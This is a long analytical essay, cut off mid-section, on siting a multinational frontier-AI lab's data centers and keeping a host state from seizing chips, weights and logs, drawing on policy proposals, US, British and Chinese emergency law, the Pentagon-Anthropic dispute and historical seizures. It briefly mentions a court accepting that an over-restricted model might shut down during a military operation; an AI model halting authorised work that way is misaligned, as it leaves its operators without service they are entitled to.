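# Where to put a joint AI lab's data centers, and how to keep the host country from seizing them

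## What a joint AI lab is and why its location matters

A joint AI lab is a project in which several governments fund, own and oversee the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Researchers have been proposing such labs since at least 2023, some to share a cost that few states can carry alone, others mainly to keep any one country from controlling the most powerful systems. Any such lab needs many chips and a lot of electricity, and the data centers that house the chips have to be on some state's territory. That host state's courts have jurisdiction over the site, and its police can get there before any other country's.

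Suppose eight governments have paid for a data center in a ninth country. The chips arrived two years ago, a new model finished training last month, and engineers from all nine countries work on the site. Then a crisis begins, such as a war scare or a test result suggesting that the model could shift the military balance. The host's police arrive with an order from the interior ministry. Foreign staff may collect their belongings, but they have to leave. The company that operates the site, which has its offices in the host's capital, receives a letter telling it to take instructions from the ministry from now on. The host has taken control of the data center without using violence, although the eight partners still legally own everything they owned the day before.

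"Seizure" here means a host taking control of shared assets against its partners' will, whether by force, by law or by orders to the operator. How much the partners lose depends on what is in the building.

### What the building holds

Compute is the capacity to train and run AI models, and it comes mostly from specialized chips. Analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Training creates a model by running thousands of chips for months to gradually adjust its weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Inference is running that model to answer a question or do a job.

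*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) points out that training takes one massive, concentrated outlay however many people later use the model, whereas inference costs grow with the number of users in each country. A joint lab therefore has good reason to train in a few big places, and much more freedom about where it runs the trained models.

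Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, projected that a frontier training run in 2030 could use tens of millions of H100-equivalents and five gigawatts of power, about the demand of a city of a million people. A data center of that size could not be moved to another country in a week of rising tension.

A model's weights are a file that can be copied. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, so a host that seizes a site containing both gets a working system immediately. If it seizes only the chips, it still has to find or train a model to run on them. A host therefore gains much more by seizing a site just after a training run ends than by seizing it halfway through.

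How the partners access the model determines what they keep after a seizure. Belfield describes two arrangements, which he compares mostly on speed and the risk of copying. In one, everybody sends requests to a central service. In the other, the lab transfers the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each member country, which run the model locally. If the partners rely on a central service, the host can cut them off the same day. Licensed copies would leave them with the last model, though not the means to train the next one, and every copy adds another place from which someone could take the weights.

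### Four proposals and where they put the machines

The earliest of the four proposals is now mostly of historical interest. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single institution with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Signatory states would outlaw any training run elsewhere above a fixed amount of computation. They suggested a limit of 10^24 arithmetic operations. By Belfield's figure, GPT-4 had already taken about twenty times that. All permitted work would happen in one highly secure facility in a neutral location. They gave Singapore as an example, citing its technical expertise, technocratic government, political stability and good relations with both Washington and Beijing. They also allowed for a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs, which would be less secure and less tightly controlled.

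Hausenloy and colleagues list protections that include networks cut off from the internet, patrols, biometric locks and background checks. These defend against spies, thieves and leaks. If a government that already controls the road to the building tried to seize it, guards meant to stop burglars would not hold out for long.

Belfield sketched a public-private partnership between the United States and its allies rather than a neutral project. The allies would include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some European states. The members would buy the next generation of chips together and use them to build one cluster in the United States, where the US national security community would run its physical, cyber and personnel security. He expected the US government to make the decisions and the allies to be content with notice and consultation. He considered a "virtual"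 cluster spread over several countries, but thought it would be less efficient and harder to secure and monitor.

The *Blueprint* of November 2025, whose lead drafter works at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is for countries that would otherwise have to choose between American and Chinese systems. Abecassis and colleagues call them "bridge powers": states with real AI talent, data and computing infrastructure but without the scale to stay at the frontier alone. They propose a semi-distributed partnership with "a few core facilities". They name no hosts, but say the partnership should use as little compute as possible in non-member states or under foreign ownership, because a foreign provider could tamper with models, expose data or cut off access in a crisis. They do not extend this reasoning to relations between members, but it applies there too, because there would be fewer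 core facilities than members and some members would have to run their most sensitive work in another member's territory.

The most detailed plan is William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", published in January 2026 as *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* by Forethought, a research group concerned with the transition to advanced AI. MacAskill defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. He models his plan on Intelsat, the body that built the first global communications satellite network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Intelsat began in 1964 with the United States holding 60.1% of the votes, though important decisions also needed some allied support. New agreements capped the American share at 40% from 1973,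 and the organization went private in 2001.

MacAskill's version has nine founding members. Five are the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are included because the chip supply chain depends on them. Members vote in proportion to their shares in the project. The United States gets 52%, the other eight founders get 15% between them, countries in good standing get 10%, and the remaining 23% is for sale to other states and to companies. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions, such as what values the model should have or when to release its weights, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders.

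The plain-English draft treaty at the end of the same note contains only the first half of that rule, two-thirds of the votes. Companies may buy shares but may not vote. If they bought the whole 23%, and the count left out non-voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of 77 voting shares, or 67.5%, enough to pass a major decision alone. Amending the treaty is a major decision, so the United States, which would host half the machines, could rewrite the clause on where they are located without sending police to a data center. Any treaty that borrows this design should keep the founders' half of the rule.

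Under MacAskill's proposal, half the compute would be on US soil and half in other founding countries. Every founder would have a kill switch and hold part of the encrypted weights. He favors sites in America because they make the project attractive to the United States, and because electricity there is cheaper and easier to expand than in most of the other founding countries. The kill switches and divided weights are there in case the United States defects by taking full control of the data centers after AGI exists.

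The danger comes after AGI because the United States needs its partners until then. The Netherlands makes the lithography machines that advanced chip factories depend on, and Forethought counts the threat to withhold such equipment among the main reasons Washington might agree to share at all. A country that alone controls a system able to do nearly any paid work may need its allies' engineers and money much less. It is hard to say how fast the allies' hold over the chip supply would fade, since factories take years to build even with such a system's help.

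MacAskill describes the note as closer to work in progress than a finished publication, and as "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". He does not currently plan to pursue this line of research. He tentatively thinks an international project is the best feasible option, but he is not confident because such a regime would be very unusual, might make decisions slowly or badly, and might concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would. The introduction to the set of papers, Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), describes the underlying bargain, in which other countries get real influence over a small number of decisions and the United States runs the project day to day.

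The choice of site matters more for a joint AI lab than for an ordinary research center because several of these plans would give the lab a monopoly on frontier training. MAGIC would ban frontier training everywhere else. Members of "Intelsat for AGI" would give up frontier training outside the project unless the project approved it. Belfield's plan would reach a similar result gradually, by having the best chips sold to the partnership first and perhaps eventually to no one else. The bridge-power plan contains no such ban. The main benefit of a monopoly is that developers can slow down without losing a race, but a partner that loses access to the joint lab has no frontier project at home to fall back on.

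### Who would do the seizing

The four proposals fall into three kinds. The state to worry about depends on the kind, so a planner should settle which kind is being considered before discussing locks and treaties.

When one strong member leads a project of allies, as in both Belfield's partnership and "Intelsat for AGI", the worry is that the leader will seize the data centers. Belfield argues that allies would keep some influence because they could always withdraw. But an ally that withdraws from a cluster in the United States leaves its chips behind, and probably the weights as well. In the history Belfield himself recounts, Britain and Canada gave the Manhattan Project research and scientists, had no part in its decisions, and were denied access to the bomb after the war. Yet the leader has the strongest security services, so its territory may be the best place to protect the weights from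 foreign spies, even though keeping them there makes it easier for the leader to seize them.

If a project includes neither the United States nor China, no member is obviously the most likely to seize its data centers. The members are closer in power, and the risk comes from whichever one hosts a core facility when its politics change. That state would also gain less from a seizure, at least on the world scale. Abecassis and colleagues, using data from October 2025, put American compute at 1,079,000 H100-equivalents, Chinese compute at 231,000 and that of the G7 countries other than the United States at 79,000. A member that seized a shared site would still be far behind the United States, but it could be far ahead of the former partners who helped pay for the site. If the project starts by renting machines in the United States, the United States becomes a host too, even though it is not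 a member.

Hausenloy and colleagues suggested that the United States and China could champion MAGIC together, but neither rival seems likely to accept a single site on the other's territory. That is the reason to consider a small neutral host. The host might want to seize the lab for itself, but it would have trouble holding it against the opposition of two great powers. It is more likely that one of those powers would pressure the host into ordering a seizure.

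A joint lab can also combine these kinds. Forethought leaves Taiwan off the list of founders partly to make it easier for China to join later. If China did join, an allies' project would have a rival as a shareholder and half its machines in the United States, and Washington would have a new motive to cut off access to them.

### How close anyone is to building one

As of early December 2026, no joint AI lab is in operation. In June, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, urged G7 leaders to form an American-led alliance to set rules for AI, but *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reported that nothing binding came of it. In October, the European Commission's president confirmed that Canada was joining Europe's network of public supercomputers (TechSpot, *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance*,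 2026), an arrangement to share computing power rather than to run a joint lab.

The closest thing to a joint AI lab is the European Future AI Initiative, which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on December 2. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a press release from the French presidency, describes a non-profit research lab with more than €1 billion in initial funding, of which private partners have pledged €800 million over five years. The project's proposed legal body still needs approval. Operations are expected to start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

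The project excludes the United States and China, and it fits the view in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) that no middle power alone can match either country. It is also small. The participating states plan to contribute 100 million chip-hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously, which is less than half the 24,000 chips in Jupiter, a single German supercomputer.

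That contribution is access to public computing infrastructure, so the machines would presumably stay under the control of whoever runs them now. A government that fell out with the others could stop granting computing hours without sending in police. But the founders promise open science, and if that includes publishing the model weights, a host would gain little by seizing them.

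## What a host country could take, and by what powers

If a joint lab were larger than the European one and kept its weights private, its host would have much more to take. The host's gain would depend on taking several things at once, because most of them are worth little alone.

### What lies within the host's reach

The chips are the hardest item to replace. The host can use them where they stand, provided the cooling, the network and enough of the operator's technicians stay. To move them, it would need another building with the same supply of power. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the Substack writer jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of such a lab, estimates that a government could repurpose existing computing capacity within weeks, whereas new chip orders take months or years. Even without the lab's model, the host could run an openly published one or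 rent out the machines.

The power supply cannot be moved, and the host controls most of it even before a seizure. Its regulators license the grid connection, and its utility can cut the power. The connection alone is worth only what other industries would pay for the electricity. But cutting the power would stop the partners' work without anyone entering the building, which may be enough for a host that mainly wants to bargain.

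The weights are much easier to carry off. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A host that got only this file, and could read it, would need its own chips to run the model, and a small country might have too few to serve more than a handful of ministries. But the partners cannot undo the copying, and the host could keep the file even if it later returned the building.

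Research code, training data and records of past experiments are just as easy to copy. Their benefits come more slowly, because they mostly help with the next model. They are also hard to use elsewhere. As jhallard points out, any lab knows how to use more chips, but a technique developed for one model's architecture may not suit another. A host that takes the whole site avoids much of this difficulty, because the code, chips and model there already work together.

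A host country could also take the lab's logs, which are easy to overlook. If the partners all use a central service, its logs record what their ministries have asked the model, and the host could read them without any AI chips. The lab could delete the logs quickly, but it has safety reasons to keep them. For example, Anthropic keeps customer data from its Claude Fable 5 model for 30 days to detect attempts to get around the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). If the lab kept its logs that long, the host could read a month of the ministries' questions.

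The host cannot copy what the staff know but have never written down, such as why an earlier training run failed or which settings are worth trying next. It can pressure its own citizens to stay, and perhaps foreigners whose visas it controls, but it cannot make any of them work well.

### From a letter to armed entry

The mildest way to take control is an order to the company that runs the site. In the United States the main tool is Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War law. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, describes its two powers. One lets the president put government orders ahead of every other customer's, which agencies routinely do in defense purchasing. The other lets him force a company to accept a contract, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defense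 requires. The government used this allocation power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but has rarely used it otherwise, and courts have hardly tested it.

If that power is as broad as its wording suggests, a president could give the host all the computing time at a joint lab's American site while the partners kept their shares. The main legal doubt is whether the host can demand products that a company does not already make. Under the current rules, a company can normally refuse an order for something it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. A demand for priority use of the existing model would therefore have a stronger legal basis than a demand that the lab retrain it. If the host had the model's weights, it could try to retrain the model itself.

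A president would also have little trouble presenting frontier AI as a matter of national defense. The Biden administration had already used another part of the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make AI companies report on their training runs, and Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act* that administrations of both parties have kept widening the definition of national defense. The act needs regular renewal, and its last extension ran to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). In October, CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reported plans to spend DPA money on fuel production, but subsidies fall under a different title, so those plans don't show whether the Title I powers are still in force. Even a lapse would offer little protection, because Congress revived the act within about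 two months when it lapsed in October 2025.

The order may come from a government other than the host's. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a state's jurisdiction over its territory from its jurisdiction over its nationals, including companies that operate abroad. In its sample of 775 data center projects outside the United States, American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the total investment. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of investment was 56%. These figures are rough because the sample ends in 2024 and depends on public announcements, and the researchers could not identify an operator for projects worth 36% of the total. If a joint lab built in the Netherlands and hired an American cloud company to run the site, the US government would have jurisdiction over the operator.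 The lab could avoid this by owning its operator and registering it in the host country.

A host can also leave the operator in charge but forbid it to serve foreigners. On June 12, 2026, a US export-control directive required Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers. The company said the letter gave no specific reasons, but it understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, which it considered a minor problem. The Commerce Department lifted the order on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return the next day.

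This letter may be the most worrying precedent for a joint lab on American soil. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier AI. A similar letter to a joint lab would lock out the partners' engineers and ministries in one evening, without a vote in Congress or police at the site. American staff could keep working, and the machines would keep running. The partners might negotiate an exemption, but they would need to have it in writing before the crisis.

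Requisition goes further, because the state takes property for its own use. The original DPA of 1950 allowed it, but Congress let that part expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A president might turn instead to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. After declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad, he can freeze property in which foreign countries or nationals have an interest, which would include every partner's share in a joint lab. He can confiscate property under the act only if the United States is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and only from foreigners who had a part in the hostilities or attack. Courts might also block a president who stretched these powers. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court recently struck down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs.

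Nationalization would permanently transfer ownership to the host country. In the United States it would probably take an act of Congress, and the Constitution would require the government to pay just compensation. The money might cover what the partners had spent on chips, but it would not give them a model or a place in the next training run. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats a formal takeover of American labs as a last resort. Washington would first require reports, then attach conditions to training and release, and then tie the labs into defense work. By that third stage, the government could already have many of the gains of owning a lab.

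Armed entry is the quickest way to seize the chips, but not a reliable way to get working ones, because staff can see it happening and anyone outside who can disable the site has an obvious reason to do so. A host that wants a working lab will probably start with a written order to the operator, which leaves the engineers in their jobs. Partners who plan mainly for soldiers are therefore preparing for the less likely case.

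### Britain and China as hosts

Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, British ministers can make emergency regulations that requisition or confiscate property, with or without compensation. The emergency has to meet a legal test, which a serious threat of war might pass but a quarrel with foreign partners would not. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them, but ministers can make new ones, and 30 days is plenty of time to copy the model weights.

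In China, the line between ordinary supervision and seizure would be harder to draw. The Cairo Review lists the means by which Beijing already steers private AI companies, including party channels, cybersecurity reviews, model registration, the allocation of compute and informal guidance from officials. These give it less need for a formal takeover. Chinese law also supports firmer measures. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to assist state intelligence work, and the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian resources once it has ordered a mobilization.

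The Foreign Investment Law of 2019 gives foreign investors some formal protection. It permits expropriation only in special circumstances, in the public interest and with compensation. But the law helps little if the operator begins to favor the host's requests. The partners could lose control gradually, which lawyers call creeping expropriation, and never be able to say when it happened.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

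The fullest recent example of a government pressing a lab on its own soil is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, formerly the Defense Department. Anthropic sold its Claude models to the military but prohibited their use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until the 27th to accept.

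Officials at the meeting threatened either to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA) and use the company's software anyway, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Rozenshtein pointed out that these threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the technology as a danger to national defense and the second treats it as essential. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day the administration chose the supply-chain label and apparently dropped the DPA threat, the legal publication Lawfare reported. Hegseth made the formal finding on March 3, and on March 6 the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to the court record as recounted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

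Anthropic sued over the label in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures, then ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing it. She found no basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model (Associated Press, 2026, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal*). On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the other law. The majority accepted that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C.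 Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to do so.

Partners in a joint lab could take some comfort from this, because the Pentagon took no weights or chips, and Anthropic refused its demands and stayed in business. But the Pentagon could buy from someone else, and OpenAI made a deal with it within hours of Anthropic's punishment. If a joint lab had a monopoly on frontier models, the host would have no other seller, so it would have a stronger reason to compel the lab than to exclude it.

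The courts also seem less useful to a foreign state. Anthropic won in San Francisco partly because the Constitution protects its right to criticize the government, and a foreign state would have a much weaker claim to that protection. The two main rulings came almost six and seven months after the formal finding and reached opposite results. A court could issue a temporary order within days, which would help, but the host could have copied everything it wanted by then.

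### Whether it matters if the staff leave

Some people who know these labs well doubt that coercion would work. jhallard imagines a government that compels a lab to remove a model's refusals. The lab complies, but takes twice as long as usual. Within a month, three or four senior researchers resign, and their teams have to reorganize around people who know the systems less well. Investors get scared, the government lends the lab money and takes board seats, and customers gradually leave. The government ends up in control of a lab that has fallen behind its rivals.

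The essay presents this scenario as invented. The evidence for its main assumption is suggestive. Meta offered researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind pay in the tens of millions of dollars but had not caught up with the leading labs when the essay appeared. A similar worry may restrain Beijing. The Cairo Review argues that a nationalized Chinese lab could lose its best researchers and fall behind even with privileged access to state computers.

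A host may need only the weights and the chips, because running a finished model takes technicians, most of whom are easier to replace than researchers. If the host wants the model for one war or one round of negotiations, it may not care that nobody is left to build the next one. jhallard concedes that a seized model would work at first, but expects it to fall behind the frontier within about three months.

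That timetable assumes that rivals keep improving. This would be true for a lab run by middle powers, whose seized model would soon fall behind American and Chinese ones. But under a plan that bans frontier training elsewhere, no other lab could lawfully train a better model, so the seized one might lead until the other countries rebuilt. The staff's departure therefore gives the partners the least protection under plans that rely on a single lab.

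Automation further weakens the threat of staff departures as a deterrent to seizure. jhallard compares a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers with one where 15 executives oversee largely automated research, and thinks a government could manage the second much as it manages a defense contractor. Partners can reasonably count on this deterrent in the lab's early years but should not rely on it later. They should also rotate their own engineers through every important team, so that those who leave can build something elsewhere.

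### When seizing pays

These considerations fit into one decision rule. A host gains by seizing when

(V × p) − C > S

Here V is the value of sole control to the host, p is the chance that the seized assets work, C is the loss the host expects from penalties, and S is the value of staying in the project. The host suffers this loss even if the seized assets don't work, so p does not multiply C.

In the worked example, five member governments have paid equal shares for one million H100-equivalents, close to the total that Abecassis and colleagues gave for the whole United States in October 2025. They have just finished training one frontier model. All the chips and the only copy of the weights are in one member's territory, and the other four reach the model through a central service. There are no special safeguards yet. Every value below is an assumption, on a scale where staying in the joint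 lab is worth 100 to the host.

| Term | Assumed value | Safeguards that change it |
|---|---:|---|
| V, value of sole control | 300 | Splitting the data centers; giving partners their own copies of the weights |
| p, chance that the assets work | 0.8 | Dividing the keys; kill switches; locks on the chips |
| C, expected penalties | 50 | Sanctions; cutting off supplies; treaty obligations |
| S, value of staying in | 100 | A larger share of the compute, the votes and future models |

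A neutral host can also lower V, because a small state can do less with a frontier model. However, a great power that wants the site might offer the host a reward for seizing it.

With these values, seizing is worth 300 × 0.8 − 50 = 190 to the host, while staying is worth 100. If the other terms stay the same, the partners can remove the incentive to seize by lowering p below 0.5, raising the penalties above 140, cutting V below 187.5 or making membership worth more than 190. They could also combine smaller changes, such as lowering p to 0.6 and raising the penalties to 90, which would make seizing worth 90, less than the 100 from staying.

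Suppose the chips are worth 100 without the weights, and the weights are worth 50 without the chips. Seizing only the chips would then bring the host 30, and seizing only the weights would leave it with a net loss of 10. Both are less than it would get by staying, so keeping the chips and weights apart would be enough to deter it. But the chips can't run the model without the weights, so the partners can't just store the weights in another country. If staff departures halved the value of sole control to 150, seizing would bring the host 70, which is also less than it would get by staying.

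The rule depends on what the host believes, so a kill switch the host doesn't know about will not deter a seizure, though it may save the partners' assets. The rule also assumes a failed seizure is worth nothing to the host, which is wrong if the host would be content to deny the model to everyone else. A kill switch does little good against such a host, because using it has the same effect.

The values will also change. If the lab's next model tripled the value of sole control to 900, seizing would be worth 670. Penalties alone would then have to exceed 620 to deter the host, more than twelve times the assumed level. Locks alone would have to keep the assets from working in more than five seizures out of six.

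## What happened when states seized shared or foreign-owned assets

Past seizures offer a rough check on some of the worked example's assumptions. In each of the five cases below, a government took control of something expensive and complicated that foreigners owned or had helped to pay for, as a host country might do with a joint AI lab. These cases are better evidence of how governments behave than of whether a seized model would run.

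### The Ottoman battleships, 1914

In July 1914 two British shipyards were each finishing a dreadnought, the most powerful type of warship at the time, for the Ottoman Empire. The Ottoman government had already paid for most of the work, partly with donations from the public, and a Turkish crew had come to England to collect one of the ships. On July 31, three days after Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, Britain moved to keep both ships, though it was not yet at war itself. They were in British service by September, sailed with the fleet at Jutland in 1916, and were sold for scrap in 1922.

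Britain offered compensation if the Ottomans stayed neutral. They joined the war on Germany's side that autumn, and Turkey gave up its claim to the money in the 1923 peace treaty.

The diplomatic harm to Britain is harder to measure. Losing the battleships probably made the Ottoman alliance with Germany more popular without causing it. The Ottoman government had been negotiating the alliance since before the seizure, and signed it on August 2. The seizure angered the Ottoman public, and Germany won favor in August by handing over two of its own warships, which took part in the raid on Russian ports that brought the Ottomans into the war.

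Britain seized the ships when they were almost ready to sail, much as a host might wait for a training run to finish. It wanted the ships for itself and also wanted to keep them away from a state that might become an enemy. Disabling the guns would have removed only the first motive.

### The Suez Canal Company, 1956

The Suez Canal Company held a concession from Egypt to run the canal until 1968. The British government owned about 44% of the company, having bought the Egyptian ruler's shares in 1875, and private investors, mostly French, owned most of the rest. On July 19, 1956, the United States withdrew an offer to help pay for the Aswan Dam, and Britain soon did the same. On July 26, President Gamal Abdel Nasser announced in a speech that Egypt was nationalizing the company. He used the name of the canal's builder, Ferdinand de Lesseps, as the signal for Egyptian teams to occupy the company's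 offices, and they did so while he was still talking.

Egypt ordered the Suez Canal's staff to stay at their posts or face prison. Most of the canal's pilots were foreigners, and many people in London and Paris doubted that Egypt could manage without them. When most of the foreign pilots left in mid-September, Egypt kept traffic moving by working its own pilots harder and recruiting others abroad.

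This weakens the argument that staff departures would ruin a seized lab. An experienced ship's officer can learn to pilot a canal in weeks. Nobody could replace a frontier research team that quickly, but the technicians who run a finished model are closer to canal pilots than to researchers in how easily they can be replaced.

The Suez Canal was still operating when Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt. Egypt then sank ships in the channel, which closed the canal from November until the following April. About two-thirds of Europe's oil had been coming through it. Under American pressure, Britain and France withdrew without recovering the canal.

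When Egypt nationalized the Suez Canal Company in 1956, it promised to pay shareholders the last price their shares had traded at in Paris before the takeover. In 1958 the two sides settled on 28.3 million Egyptian pounds, then about $81 million, and the company kept its property outside Egypt. It continued for decades as an investment business.

### Iran's share of Eurodif

Eurodif is the closest of the five to a joint AI lab. Several countries paid for one very expensive, power-hungry plant on one member's territory, and each expected a share of the output. The plant, at Tricastin in southern France, enriched uranium, raising the proportion of the isotope that reactors can use. France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden set up the company in 1973. Sweden soon left, and Iran took its place through a joint holding company with France. Iran owned 40% of the holding company, which owned 25% of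 Eurodif, giving Iran an indirect 10% share. The Shah's government also lent $1 billion toward construction.

The Shah fell in February 1979, the year Eurodif's enrichment plant opened. The new government cut back Iran's nuclear program and stopped paying Eurodif. When it later asked for Iran's share of the enriched uranium, France refused. The plant ran for 33 years, and Iran never received any of its output.

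France could argue that Iran had abandoned its contracts, and Iran could argue that it had lent the money and still owned a tenth of the business. They fought over the loan until a 1991 settlement, under which France repaid about $1.6 billion in all. Iran kept its shares but still got no uranium. Iranian officials have since cited the episode as a reason to enrich uranium at home.

France withheld uranium from Iran without needing to send police or pass a nationalization law, because a French operator already ran the plant. The Belgians, Italians and Spanish still got their uranium and had little reason to confront France over Iran. The host of a joint lab could similarly close one partner's accounts on the central service while everyone else's kept working. In the worked example, the expected penalties of 50 assume that the host offends all four partners at once. They should be much lower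 if it excludes only the least popular one.

### The aircraft Russia kept

In early 2022 Russian airlines were flying several hundred aircraft owned by foreign leasing companies. Fortune (2022) counted about 515, worth around $10 billion, though totals vary with how each source defines foreign-owned. The fullest account of what happened to them is the London High Court's June 2025 judgment, *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims, Re* (The National Archives), which covers the first weeks almost day by day.

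Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24. The next day the European Union banned the supply of aircraft to Russia and gave leasing companies until March 28 to wind down existing contracts. On February 26 AerCap, the world's largest aircraft lessor, asked its Russian customers to fly its planes to France, Spain or Ireland.

The Russian aviation authority responded with telegrams and recommendations. On March 2 it told airlines to report any demands from the owners by noon that day. On March 3 it recommended that they not ground planes without its approval. On March 4 its regional offices told airlines to apply to register the planes in Russia, and the authority ordered special controls on access to the maintenance records. On March 5 it advised airlines to stop flying abroad, where owners might have the planes impounded. According to a leak that day, the transport ministry's lawyers had written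 that such telegrams had no legal force. A formal export ban took effect on March 10, two weeks after the invasion, and a later resolution let airlines re-register planes without the owner's consent.

The owners recovered mainly planes that were outside Russia or left in time. AerCap got back planes that had flown to Turkey and Egypt, but twice failed to stop one from leaving the Dominican Republic. Russia's transport minister, Vitaly Savelyev, put the country's losses at 78 aircraft in March 2022 and at 75 a year later. He added that the owners had wanted 595. For a joint lab, the equivalent of the recovered planes would be any copies of the weights and code that the partners already held outside the host country.

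Western governments cut off spare parts, but this grounded the fleet much more slowly than one might expect. Foreign-made aircraft were carrying about 95% of Russian passenger traffic in the spring of 2022. Russian airlines carried 95 million passengers that year, down from 111 million in 2021. The London barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court (2025) noted three years after the seizure that most of the planes in the court case were still in Russia carrying passengers. The two Boeings that the airline S7 returned were of a type Russia had banned from flying, and the paperwork still took eight months.

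Russian officials described their handling of the planes differently to different audiences. In March 2022 Savelyev told a parliamentary committee that the West would keep the planes if they went there for servicing, because "we took someone else's property". In June he said on television that Russia had expropriated nothing, since the airlines were still paying rent in roubles into special accounts at the central bank. A host that has taken over a lab could likewise keep paying its partners dividends and deny that it had expropriated anything.

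Russia did eventually pay for many of the planes. In 2023, the state's wealth fund put almost 297 billion roubles toward deals for 162 aircraft (Interfax, 2025), or roughly $21 million each at the exchange rate used by Insurance Journal (2024). Some airlines also contributed money. By March 2024, they had put more than 170 of about 400 foreign lessors' aircraft on the Russian register through purchases and settlements, not counting planes whose foreign owners had received nothing (Interfax, 2024). AerCap alone received $1.3 billion from Russian insurers in the second half of 2023.

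For the rest, the owners turned to their own insurers. The claims in the London case covered 147 aircraft and 16 spare engines, insured for over $4.5 billion. Some insurers argued that nothing had been lost, because the planes were undamaged and still with the airlines that had leased them. Insurers could make the same argument to partners in a joint lab if the host left the operator in place and only told it whom to obey. The judge in the London case rejected the argument and found that the owners had lost the planes on March 10, 2022, through an act of the Russian government, so the insurers who covered war risks had to pay (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims*, 2025).

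Because of that finding, AerCap won just over $1 billion under its war-risks policy, which had a limit of $1.2 billion, instead of the roughly $2 billion it had sought under its broader policy, according to Tobin (2026), in *War Risks Insurers Win Bid to Appeal UK Ruling on Jets Lost*. The insurers received permission to appeal in March 2026. Another trial, on the insurance that the airlines had arranged, opened in the autumn, according to Law360's *New Russia Aircraft Trial Tests Claims Against Reinsurers*. Those claims are in London only because another English judge decided that the owners were very unlikely to get a fair trial in Russia. A joint lab's contracts should therefore send disputes somewhere other than the host country's courts.

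AerCap took a net charge of $2.7 billion in 2022 for its losses in Russia and Ukraine, according to Law Society Gazette's *AerCap's $1 billion award in insurance case*, but by the middle of 2026 it had recovered about $3 billion (The Currency (2026)). Half of that came in 2025, by the company's figures in Stockwatch (2026). Western insurers supplied much of the money, so Russia paid far less than AerCap recovered. A joint lab also could not use such a payment to replace its only model, as AerCap can to replace an aircraft.

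### Nexperia since September 2025

Nexperia is a Dutch company owned by Wingtech, a Chinese company listed in Shanghai. It makes simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. In September 2025 the Dutch government invoked a 1952 emergency supply law that let it block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. The government said it was worried about how Nexperia's management was treating the European business and its technology. Within days an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, and transferred control of almost all the shares to a custodian. Wingtech remained the owner, and the Dutch state paid it nothing.

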